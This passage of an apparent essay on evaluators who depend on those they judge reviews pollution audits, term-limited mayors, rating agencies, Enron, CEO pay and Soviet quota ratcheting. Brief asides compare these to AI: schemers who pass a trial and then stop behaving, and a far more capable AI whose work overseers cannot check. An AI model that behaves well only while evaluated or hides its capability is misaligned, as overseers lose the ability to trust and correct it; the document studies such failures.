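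The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

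Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Better information therefore changed the behaviour of plants that were likely to face severe penalties, while the others had little reason to clean up.

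Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the reform together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. They had reasons for combining them. An auditor could pocket a higher fee, or share it with the plant, if nobody checked the readings. Backchecks alone would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor for the following year. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. Someone who copied only the cheapest part could not count on an improvement close to 80%.

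The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest of the reform, which provides some evidence about its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the reform jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Apparently, auditors who were already independent and faced backchecks could still report more accurately. But this is a comparison over time, so something else could have changed in the same season.

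### Do auditors believe their own reports?

An auditor who writes down a dust reading that nobody took knows it is false. Financial auditors often face vaguer questions, such as how to record the purchase of a football team that loses money every year. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, some captured evaluators sincerely think they are doing their job.

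The first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. The auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the company group approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor group. The auditors' own figures also leaned towards the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

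The effect is small, though the auditors had several reasons to be careful. The consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how that reflected on them. They also had nothing to gain from the client, which was imaginary.

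This experiment could not separate what the auditors believed from what they were willing to sign. To distinguish the two, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and divided them into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller bargained over the price of an internet company. The agents first advised their clients, then told the experimenters privately what they thought the company was worth. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors.

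Agents who had knowingly exaggerated to help a client now had a reason to stop, but the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. The agents knew their role had affected them somewhat but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, but each group was about $3–4 million away from the professors' estimate. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' estimate, and only 25% were.

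Money explained less of this bias than Moore and colleagues had expected. Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains and some could hope for future business from the client, but the private bias did not differ detectably between these groups. In the follow-up, every agent received a flat fee and the private estimates still favoured the client, so Prendergast's remedy for yes-men, a flat salary, would not have been enough here. Agents who had chatted with their clients beforehand were not detectably more biased than those who never met them. Taking someone's side seems to have shifted the agents' judgement even when they gained nothing by it.

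The result has other possible explanations. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, the agents may have wanted their private figures to look consistent with the advice they had just given, and $3 was a small reward for admitting a change of mind. The agents had also just seen their clients' own valuations, which could have influenced them, although the difference between the two sides remained after a statistical adjustment for this. Unlike real auditors, the participants did not risk prosecution.

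Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment partly as a test of this psychology. Earlier work by Bazerman and others had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial. If the bias were that fixed, changing the auditors' incentives should have had little effect. In Gujarat it had a large effect, which suggests that much of the false reporting there was deliberate. The results probably differ because auditors have much less room to deceive themselves about a dust reading than about the value of a young internet company.

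Fines and prison sentences may deter an evaluator who lies, but they won't help one who underestimates their own bias to correct for it. Asking a sincerely biased evaluator for an honest account of the client's influence isn't much use either. Barring clients from choosing their auditors could reduce both lying and sincere bias, provided the auditors then come to see themselves as working for someone else.

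### Mayors who cannot run again

Under the old system in Gujarat, an auditor needed a plant's approval to be hired again. Term limits show what happens when an approval-seeker keeps the job but needs approval much less. A mayor in a final term has the same budget and staff as before, but voters can no longer reward or punish him at the next election.

Brazil changed its constitution in 1997 to let mayors serve two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began an anti-corruption programme that chose municipalities to audit by public lottery, with journalists and political parties watching the draw. About ten to fifteen auditors went to each municipality to trace the federal money it had received since 2001. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the resulting reports on 476 municipalities, 270 with first-term mayors and 206 with second-term mayors.

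They read the reports and added up the money involved in rigged purchases, diverted funds and inflated invoices. In the municipality of Itapetinga, for example, officials invited bids to supply school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

Corruption affected 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and between their municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could run again stole 27% less, a difference of about $55,000 per municipality. An earlier draft, Ferraz and Finan (2007), *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, reported a larger effect in the same direction. In that draft, the share stolen was 57% higher under final-term mayors, or equivalently 36% lower under mayors who could run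 again.

The paper models why a dishonest mayor might behave well for one term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he expects to steal 50 in a second term, values the prestige of office at 20, and counts future benefits at 80% of their value. A second term is then worth 0.8 × (50 + 20) = 56 to him. Stealing in his first term would lose him re-election, so he passes up any theft worth less than 56 and takes any worth more. In his second term he steals whatever he can.

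The voters see only results. Suppose half of all new mayors are honest and 60% of the dishonest ones never meet a temptation above 56. Of 100 new mayors, 50 honest and 30 dishonest ones then produce good results and win re-election. The election removes 20 dishonest mayors, but 30 of the 80 who remain are dishonest and no longer have a reason to hide it. Cotra's eight-year-old heir would face the same problem after a work trial, because the schemers who passed would no longer need to impress anyone.

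Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors steal more for reasons other than re-election incentives, and the difference held in all three comparisons. Second-term mayors have had longer to learn how to steal, so the researchers compared them with first-term mayors who had just as much political experience. Mayors who win re-election may also be unusually able, which could make them better at stealing. The result hardly changed when second-term mayors were compared with first-term mayors who went on to win the next election. Finally, places that re-elect their mayors may differ from places that don't, so the researchers compared municipalities where the sitting mayor had narrowly won in 2000 with those where the mayor had narrowly lost.

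Other details are also consistent with mayors caring about votes. The difference between first-term and second-term mayors was 9 percentage points in municipalities without local media, but small where local media or public prosecutors were present. The difference was larger where elections were competitive. If second-term mayors stole more only because they had learned how, these conditions should matter less. Eligibility for re-election also did not have the same influence on faults that voters were unlikely to notice, such as badly stored medicines or missing school attendance records. Ferraz and Finan concede that they cannot entirely rule out learning.

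Many of these mayors seem to have valued voters' approval as a means to other ends, since they took less care to earn it once they had little left to gain from it. Some hoped to return after a break, but only 12% of second-term mayors won the office again in 2008. Perhaps more surprisingly, the change was limited. Second-term mayors stole more, but the auditors still found no corruption in over 90% of the money they examined. Honesty may explain some of this restraint and fear of the courts some of the rest, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

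### Giving leaders more power

In Brazil, the voters' hold on mayors weakened while the mayors' powers stayed much the same. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did roughly the opposite by varying how much power leaders had. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided how to divide points, which the researchers exchanged for money, between themselves and one or more followers who had no say.

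With a single follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had more power because they had three followers, who shared the loss of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points while their followers lost 180. The selfish options always left the group with fewer points in total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option.

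| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% endorsed the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result to everyone. Then 168 students became leaders for fifteen rounds. Of these, 72 gained power as they played, with two more followers after five rounds and a more lucrative selfish option after ten.

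Most of the leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among those whose power stayed the same, 47% kept to this throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them against the effect of growing power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. That finding is less secure than the main one because the researchers measured the hormone but did not vary it.

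Part of the result may come from features of the game that accompany power but are distinct from it. As Bendahan and colleagues point out, a leader with three followers did less harm to each of them, taking 20 points from each instead of 60 from one. The fourth option also tripled the reward for being selfish. Leaders may have responded to a bigger temptation, or to a theft that felt less wrong, without any change in their character. Real power often brings both, so the experiment may still be a fair guide to how powerful people behave.

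The followers also had no hold over their leader in any version of the game, since they could not dismiss, fine or even identify the leader. So the experiment can't show what an agent does when an evaluator's hold weakens, only that more power weakened whatever restraint the leaders already had.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Bendahan and colleagues' result, and other findings about power have not held up well. One widely noticed study reported that people made to feel powerful became better at golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the golf experiment twice with large samples and tried several variations in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*. They concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. Putting a golf ball has little to do with greed, and Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders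 control over real money, whereas many earlier researchers only asked people to imagine or remember having power. But their result comes from one team and two groups of Swiss students, so it deserves less confidence than the audits in Gujarat.

### Who could change the rules

These cases are informative because the agents could not refuse the change. Industry in Gujarat had sued to overturn the audit requirement and lost. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and about a tenth of the plants in the experiment had lost their utilities at least once in the year before it began. When the researchers took away a plant's choice of auditor, its owner could reduce pollution, accept worse reports or file no audit, as about 30% of plants did under either system. But the owner could not appoint a friendlier regulator. Brazil's mayors could not give themselves a third term or take their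 municipality out of the lottery, and the Swiss students had only the options the experimenters offered.

The experiments therefore cover only some of the six responses. In them, agents please their evaluator, hide information, choose an evaluator or disregard one who can no longer reward them, but no agent is strong enough to control or replace the authority that sets the rules. A plant owner who became more honest when the state imposed an independent auditor might have blocked the reform if he had enough influence over the state.

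Even the Gujarat reform might not have lasted. Duflo and colleagues followed it for only two years and warned that the engineers who did the backchecks could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Someone whom the plants couldn't influence would then have had to check the engineers. The engineers could also repeat the auditors' work because they used the same instruments and standard procedures and had plenty of experience with them, but people may not be able to repeat the work of a far more capable AI.

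## Rating agencies, auditors and boards that depend on those they judge

A company or bank that borrows by selling bonds usually hires a credit rating agency to grade them. The grades run from AAA, for debt the agency considers almost certain to be repaid, through AA, A and BBB, and then down into high-yield or "junk" debt. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters into smaller steps called notches. Investors rely on the grades because they know far less than the seller about what they are buying. But the seller, or issuer, picks and pays the agency, just as the factories in Gujarat picked and paid their pollution auditors.

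A rating agency that refuses an issuer a good rating may lose the fee at once, while any damage to its reputation from granting an undeserved one may take years to appear. Nobody has randomly assigned agencies to issuers to see which risk influences ratings more, so researchers look for signs of leniency in ratings, prices and later losses.

### Shopping and catering

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) distinguishes two ways an issuer can get a flattering grade. Suppose a bank asks three agencies for a preliminary opinion on the same bond, and they suggest AA, A and BBB. The bank is shopping if it buys only the AA and doesn't disclose the others. All three agencies have then been honest, but investors see only the highest rating. The strictest agency is catering if it hears that it is about to lose the business and raises its grade to AA.

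An issuer that shops for ratings chooses its evaluator, while an issuer whose agency caters to it has gained some control over the evaluator's judgement. If issuers had to disclose every opinion they asked for, investors could allow for the ones that went unused. Disclosure would do much less about catering, because the agencies would appear to agree.

### Large issuers of mortgage securities

During the American housing boom, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors slices of the borrowers' payments. The top slice is paid first, and the bottom slice takes the first losses. If the top slice of a $100 million pool is $80 million, its owners lose nothing until the pool has lost $20 million. If the top slice is $90 million, they have half as much protection. Issuers like a large top slice because it is rated AAA, and investors accept lower interest on AAA debt. A lenient agency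 lets more of the pool count as AAA.

A few large banks sold many of these securities, so they could take a lot of work away from an agency that displeased them. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, and at the peak it earned 44% of its revenue from rating pooled and sliced debt, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tests whether the three main agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, favoured their biggest customers. It measures an issuer's size by its market share in the previous year, which is also a rough measure of its influence over the agencies.

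In 2000, the AAA slice made up just over 96% of a typical deal, whether the issuer was large or small. The share then fell less for large issuers than for small ones, and the gap was widest in 2006. This comparison alone can't prove much, because He and colleagues could not observe everything about the mortgages in each pool, so they also looked at the interest investors demanded. On slices with the same grade sold between 2004 and 2006, investors required about 0.15 percentage points more from large issuers than from small ones. The average premium over a benchmark rate was 1.47 points. There was no significant difference in the years before the boom.

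By April 2009, slices that large issuers had sold during the boom had fallen in price about 10% more than similar slices from small issuers. The extra interest at the time of sale accounted for only a little of this gap. Investors had apparently noticed the problem but underestimated it.

Large issuers might have put worse mortgages into their pools. The agencies would still have graded the slices too high, but perhaps because they missed the faults and not because they feared losing a customer. He and colleagues tried to address this by comparing each issuer with itself in years when its market share was larger or smaller. The differences in interest and in later losses on the lower-rated slices remained, but the difference in losses on AAA slices did not. The gap opened when the agencies had most to gain from repeat business, which fits the idea that large issuers had a hold over them.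 But lending standards were also slipping in those years, and if they slipped most at the large issuers, the figures would look much the same.

### Slices larger than the model allowed

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) came closer to observing the agencies' judgement directly. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts, such as company loans or slices of mortgage securities, that a bank divides into new slices. As the paper describes the rating process, the bank can run the agency's own software for free, so it often knows the likely result before it asks for a rating. The sale documents usually make particular grades a condition of the sale. The bank and the agency's analysts may discuss the assumptions behind the grade, and if they can't agree, the bank can pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

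Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three big rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the AAA slice the agency's model would allow with the one the agency finally approved. The approved slice was bigger in 84% of cases. On average, it took up 12.1 percentage points more of the deal than the model implied.

The agency added the most to deals with the smallest AAA slices under the model. In the bottom fifth, the AAA slice was 42.6% of the deal under the model, and the agency added 26.8 points, for a total of 69.4%. The lower slices could therefore absorb losses of only 30.6% of the deal before the AAA investors lost anything, instead of 57.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing, and the AAA slice came to 85.3%.

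Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model. They might know, for example, that a deal has an experienced manager or that an insurer has guaranteed part of it. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons, and none explained the additions to the AAA slice. Deals with larger additions also suffered more downgrades by July 2009. Those deals may have held riskier debts to begin with, but the size of the AAA slice is supposed to account for that risk, so the additions do not look like good judgement.

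The agency also applied its own definition of AAA leniently. Only 1.4% of the AAA slices issued up to March 2007 met the agency's stated limit on the chance of default, and most of the rest met only the looser limit for AA. From around the beginning of April 2007, most new deals met the AAA limit exactly. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either the additions or the looser limit, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

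None of this shows what the analysts were thinking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the agencies, examined more than two million of their emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote of one deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Other analysts may have believed in their adjustments, like the sellers' agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues who overvalued an internet company even when they were paid to be accurate.

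*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) offers a different explanation. A AAA grade is supposed to mean that default is extremely unlikely, so an agency has to separate very safe deals from fairly safe ones. If the two look much alike when the agency has to decide, even an honest agency can't separate them that precisely. This may explain why so many grades failed together, but not why an agency with its own model adjusted the results upwards five times out of six, or why large issuers would fare better than small ones. An evaluator can be unable to judge precisely and also depend on its customers. If it can't tell which grade is right, it has little basis for refusing a customer who insists on the higher one.

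### Which of the two happened?

Griffin and Tang had data from only one agency, so they could not tell whether it was responding to its rivals. The later study with Nickerson used records from both Moody's and S&P to compare shopping with catering.

If issuers shop among honest agencies, a deal with one rating should be worse than a deal with two, because the missing rating was probably unfavourable. Investors in mortgage securities seem to have reasoned this way. A study by He and colleagues found that investors demanded about 9% higher yields on lower-rated slices with one rating than on those with ratings from all three agencies. But among 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. Few issuers had dropped the stricter agency. Of the AAA debt rated by either agency, 84.7% was rated by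 both, and the two ratings nearly always matched.

The agencies gave matching grades despite a good deal of disagreement about the risks. For 724 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues could see the assumptions each agency had made. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 58%. These differences should have produced AAA slices of different sizes, but the agency with the more pessimistic assumptions tended to allow more AAA debt than its own model supported. When Moody's assumptions would have allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P raised its figure by about 4%.

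When S&P was initially more pessimistic about a CDO than Moody's, it later downgraded that CDO further than Moody's did, and the reverse was true when Moody's had been more pessimistic. This makes it less likely that S&P's analysts were learning from Moody's by treating its optimism as a sign that a deal was safer than it looked. The agencies seem to have set their own opinions aside while the issuer was choosing whom to pay and returned to them afterwards.

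The comparison of deals with one and two ratings is weaker evidence, because issuers did not decide at random how many ratings to buy. They may have sought a second AAA for the deals that were hardest to sell. The study also does not rule out a role for shopping, because an issuer's threat to shop gives an agency a reason to cater. Two evaluators who compete for the same customer may therefore be no better than one, and their agreement may give investors false confidence.

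### When the investor wants the high grade

A life insurer in the United States may understand perfectly well how risky a bond is and still want a flattering grade to show its regulator. This complicates the popular proposal to have investors pay for ratings because they would rather know the truth. Insurers promise to pay customers decades from now, so state regulators require them to hold capital, a cushion of their own money, against losses on their bonds. The better a bond's grade, the less capital the insurer needs. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* gives the example of a $100 million bond rated BBB, for which an insurer sets aside about $1.5 million. A lower grade of BB+ would more than double that amount.

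Insurers increasingly rely on private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and a few investors. Institutional Investor reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion to $481 billion between 2018 and 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bonds. Most of the private ratings insurers use come from three firms outside the big three: Egan-Jones, Morningstar DBRS and KBRA (formerly Kroll Bond Rating Agency). These firms say they offer expertise in unusual debts and serve borrowers whom the larger agencies neglect.

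The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, has treated the same grade from any recognised agency as equivalent. An insurer can therefore reduce its required capital by finding a more generous agency, even if its bonds are no safer.

The NAIC also has a valuation office that grades some bonds itself. In 2024 its analysts published a report on 109 securities that had moved from the office's own grade to a private one during 2023. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private grades were 2.74 notches higher on average, 3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and that 17 securities moved from junk to investment grade, meaning BBB− or better. Accounts of the report disagree about how many securities received a higher grade. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) put the figure at about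 97%, while a Financial Times article, reprinted in a submission to European regulators by the rating agency Scope Ratings (2026), counted 80% up, 4% down and the rest unchanged.

The valuation office works for the regulators, so its grades are a useful check on the private ones, but the insurers chose which bonds to move. Suppose a private agency would grade 100 bonds three notches higher than the office, 100 the same and 100 three notches lower. The agency is as strict as the office on average, but if insurers ask for its grades first and switch only when they gain, a study of the switched bonds will find grades three notches higher. The report therefore can't show that private agencies are lenient, but it does show a problem for regulators, because shopping for grades can by itself leave an insurer with too little capital.

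### A report and its withdrawal

The report attracted little attention until the agencies began to argue over it. Fitch cited it in a paper that criticised smaller competitors, and republished the paper in May 2025. KBRA objected that the findings rested on 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held, and accused Fitch of using weak research to win business. The way the sample arose is a more serious fault than its size. A random sample of 109 could have revealed a gap of nearly three notches quite reliably, but a much larger group of bonds that insurers had picked for their better grades would still mislead. Fitch was not neutral either. It issued more private ratings than either of the other two large agencies, and the report had found the large agencies generous too.

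The NAIC had removed the report from its website by the time Fitch republished its paper. In a notice dated 15 May 2025, it attributed the removal to "further editorial work" and expressed concern that people could misconstrue the report's information or use it inappropriately (NAIC, 2025). The Royal Gazette says that the withdrawal followed pressure from the industry, and that no revised version had appeared by June 2026. The NAIC may have been correcting a mistake or giving way to the people it examines. Its notice named no mistake, but it later sought more power over private ratings, so this episode alone is not enough to infer capture.

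The NAIC voted in August 2024 to let its valuation office challenge ratings that seemed unreasonable. The new power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA later reported a delay. The NAIC describes a process that flags ratings at least three notches away from its own analysis for further scrutiny. This threshold would catch the most generous ratings, but an agency that consistently rated two notches too high could pass. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the association was planning further checks on ratings and valuations.

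### Larger studies of private ratings

In 2026, several teams used insurers' annual filings to study far more bonds than the NAIC had. Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School examined more than $4 trillion of assets. According to The Royal Gazette, they found that privately rated debt was about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade, equivalent to a difference of two to three notches. Yet agencies downgraded the privately rated debt less often. Loss rates were below 1% in both groups, but the economy had been fairly healthy.

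KBRA published a detailed reply in which Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) argue that the study does not test ratings directly. It measures loss by an accounting entry that insurers make when they expect not to recover a bond's full value. A bond can default without such an entry, and the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. The data do not include the agency behind each rating, so a few lenient agencies could account for the whole result. Cox and colleagues note that the strongest evidence comes from junk bonds, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. They add that even if the study is right, insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, or roughly 0.5% of what they have.

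KBRA sells private ratings and so has an interest in the outcome, but several of these objections are reasonable, and other studies help to answer them. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds required less capital, by about 1.9% of their value, yet paid higher interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Comparing bonds from one company removes most differences between borrowers, but one bond may still be safer than another, for example because it is backed by property. The study adjusted for observable differences of this kind.

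Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, counted a bond as defaulted if it had fallen into the regulators' lowest category. Among bonds that began as investment grade, 0.43% of the privately rated ones reached that category each year, compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. Among junk bonds the rates were nearly equal. Cox and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Columbia results, so researchers do not yet agree on which grades are inflated. The comparison rests on 64 defaults among privately rated bonds and 172 among publicly rated ones, few enough that chance could have strongly affected the rates.

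Drexler and Polacek also found that investors demanded 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds than on similar publicly rated bonds. Part of the extra interest compensates investors for the difficulty of selling these bonds, so treating all of it as a sign of hidden risk would overstate how inflated the ratings are. Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings are about one notch too high overall, and about three notches too high for investment-grade bonds.

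The higher interest suggests that the buyers were not fooled. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for each bond's interest rate, a private rating added almost nothing to their ability to predict default. The flattering grades therefore mislead regulators more than insurers, and policyholders could bear the loss if an insurer fails. Earlier research had found that agencies were stricter when investors paid them, but that probably depends on why the investors want the rating. If they want it to satisfy someone else, they have the same reason as an issuer to prefer a lenient agency.

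A change in capital rules seems to have made private ratings more attractive to insurers. Until 2021, regulators sorted bonds into six broad groups, and an insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.39% of a bond's value whether it was rated AAA or A−. Insurers responded by buying the riskiest bonds in each group. The regulators then introduced twenty groups, requiring 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−. The new scale measured risk more finely, but it also gave insurers more to gain from each step up in rating. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the insurers whose capital requirements were due to rise most shifted furthest into privately rated bonds. Their investments became safer on paper, but about half of the improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated ratings, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

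### Arthur Andersen and Enron

A company normally has only one auditor at a time, so it can't collect several opinions and publish the best, as it can with rating agencies. But it can offer an agreeable auditor other paid work. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half for auditing its accounts and the rest for consulting and other work.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. A memo of the meeting, which congressional investigators later released, records that they worried about Enron's aggressive accounting and its dealings with partnerships run by its own finance chief, but also that they thought fees could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an internal specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and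 in March Andersen removed him from work on the company.

Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. An inquiry for Enron's board, led by the law dean William Powers, concluded that the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed in its professional duties. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, after its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, because the jury had received faulty instructions.

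Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have survived without it. The Houston office and the partner in charge of the account, David Duncan, had far more to lose. A large organisation may look independent of a client even when the people judging that client depend on it heavily. Still, we can't tell from one famous collapse how often dependence corrupts an audit.

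### Chief executives and the measures that decide their pay

A board of directors also judges someone it may depend on. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive bargains for a friendlier board. In *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* (2011), Adair Morse, Vikram Nanda and Amit Seru asked whether powerful chief executives persuade their boards to put more weight on whichever performance measure looks best.

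Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus of $100,000 for each percentage point of performance, and the board gives equal weight to growth in the share price and in profits. The share price rises by 20% and profits by 2%, so performance is 11% and the bonus is $1.1 million. If the board decides afterwards that the share price should count for 90%, performance becomes 18.2% and the bonus rises to $1.82 million, though the company has done no better. If profits grow faster than the share price next year, the board can shift the weight to profits. The bonus would still appear to depend on results.

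Outsiders rarely see a board change the weights it gives to different performance measures when setting pay, so Morse and colleagues inferred it from the pay itself. They counted chief executives as powerful if, for example, they held several top posts at once or had been in office when most of the directors were appointed. Powerful chief executives' pay followed the better of the company's results more closely than other chief executives' pay did. They estimated that rigging pay by shifting weight toward the better results accounted for at least 10% of the link between pay and performance. Companies where rigging was one standard deviation above average went on to lose 4.8% of their value.

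Powerful chief executives may differ from others in ways that justify some of this. A board might sensibly give less weight to the share price in a year when the whole market crashes, and an able chief executive may have both a strong position and a board that trusts him enough to be flexible. The later fall in value counts against this innocent explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company with one unusually good result is likely to do less well the next year whatever its board does about pay.

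If the power explanation is right, the chief executive needs only some influence over which true figures count, and does not have to falsify any figure or replace any director. An investor who checked the accounts would find nothing wrong, and would have to know what the board had agreed at the start of the year to notice the change.

### What flattery does to its target

The chief executive is also an evaluator, because he decides the careers of the managers below him. In *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern studied how those managers, and some directors, affected his judgement. They surveyed people at the top of large and medium-sized American companies about flattery of the chief executive and agreement with his opinions, including insincere agreement.

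Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement had more confidence in their own strategic judgement and leadership. They were also less likely to change course when the company did badly, and poor results were more likely to persist. Prendergast's yes-man deprives his superior of information, but she still knows that she might be wrong. Park and colleagues' results suggest that repeated agreement can remove that doubt too, making an evaluator less likely to look for the mistakes that flattery conceals.

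The survey doesn't show whether the flattery or the confidence came first. Vain chief executives may encourage flattery and punish dissent, in which case their confidence would cause the flattery. Or a long record of success might both attract admiration and give a chief executive good reason to wait out a bad year. People's memories of how often they flattered the boss are also not very reliable. An experiment that varied the flattery at random would separate these possibilities, but few companies would agree to take part.

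The flatterers in this study did not need leverage over the chief executive. They could not withdraw a fee, and most of them depended on him more than he depended on them. An approval-seeker may therefore weaken its evaluator just by continuing to please it, even if it does not intend to and would gain nothing from the company's decline.

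## Public bodies that learn to meet their targets

Governments often judge hospitals, schools and state factories by numbers, partly so that a manager's charm counts for less. But a hospital judged by its waiting list usually keeps that list itself, and it can shorten the list on paper without treating anyone sooner.

### Ways of gaming a target

A city might tell its library to help 80% of visitors within ten minutes. The library may shift effort to what the city counts, by moving staff from the children's reading room to the help desk. It may bunch its results at the threshold, by serving someone who has waited nine minutes before someone whose fifteen-minute wait has already missed the target. It may reclassify difficult questions as "research appointments", which don't count. Or it may invent the data, by recording an eight-minute wait for every visitor.

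An independent check on the measured figure can miss damage done elsewhere. An inspector who timed waits at the help desk would soon notice invented times, but would not discover the neglected reading room, because the waits really have become shorter.

### The Soviet ratchet

Soviet planners gave each factory an output quota. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) reports that a director who missed the monthly plan by 1% lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and sometimes far more. The planners wanted demanding quotas but knew less than the directors about what each factory could make. Planners usually respond to this problem by revising the scheme over time in light of each firm's performance, according to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. If this year's output sets next year's quota, a good year makes the next one harder.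 *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed the resulting trade-off between a higher reward now and tougher targets later.

Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes in a good year and 105 in a bad one. The director earns 50 for meeting the quota and 1 more for each tonne above it. The first quota is 100, and every later quota equals the previous year's output. The table compares a director who always makes as much as possible with one who always stops at 105.

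| Year | Quota, full output | Output | Bonus | Quota, holding back | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 100 | 120 | 70 | 100 | 105 | 55 |
| 2 (bad) | 120 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 50 |
| 3 (good) | 105 | 120 | 65 | 105 | 105 | 50 |
| Total | | 345 | 135 | | 315 | 155 |

The cautious director earns 20 more by making 30 tonnes less. The planners see 105 tonnes three years running and may conclude that the factory can make no more. Unlike Prendergast's yes-man, who tries to impress his superior, this director gains by seeming less capable than he is. The economist Alec Nove observed in 1958 that a wise Soviet director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%. A director who expected to leave the next year would not have had this reason to hold back.

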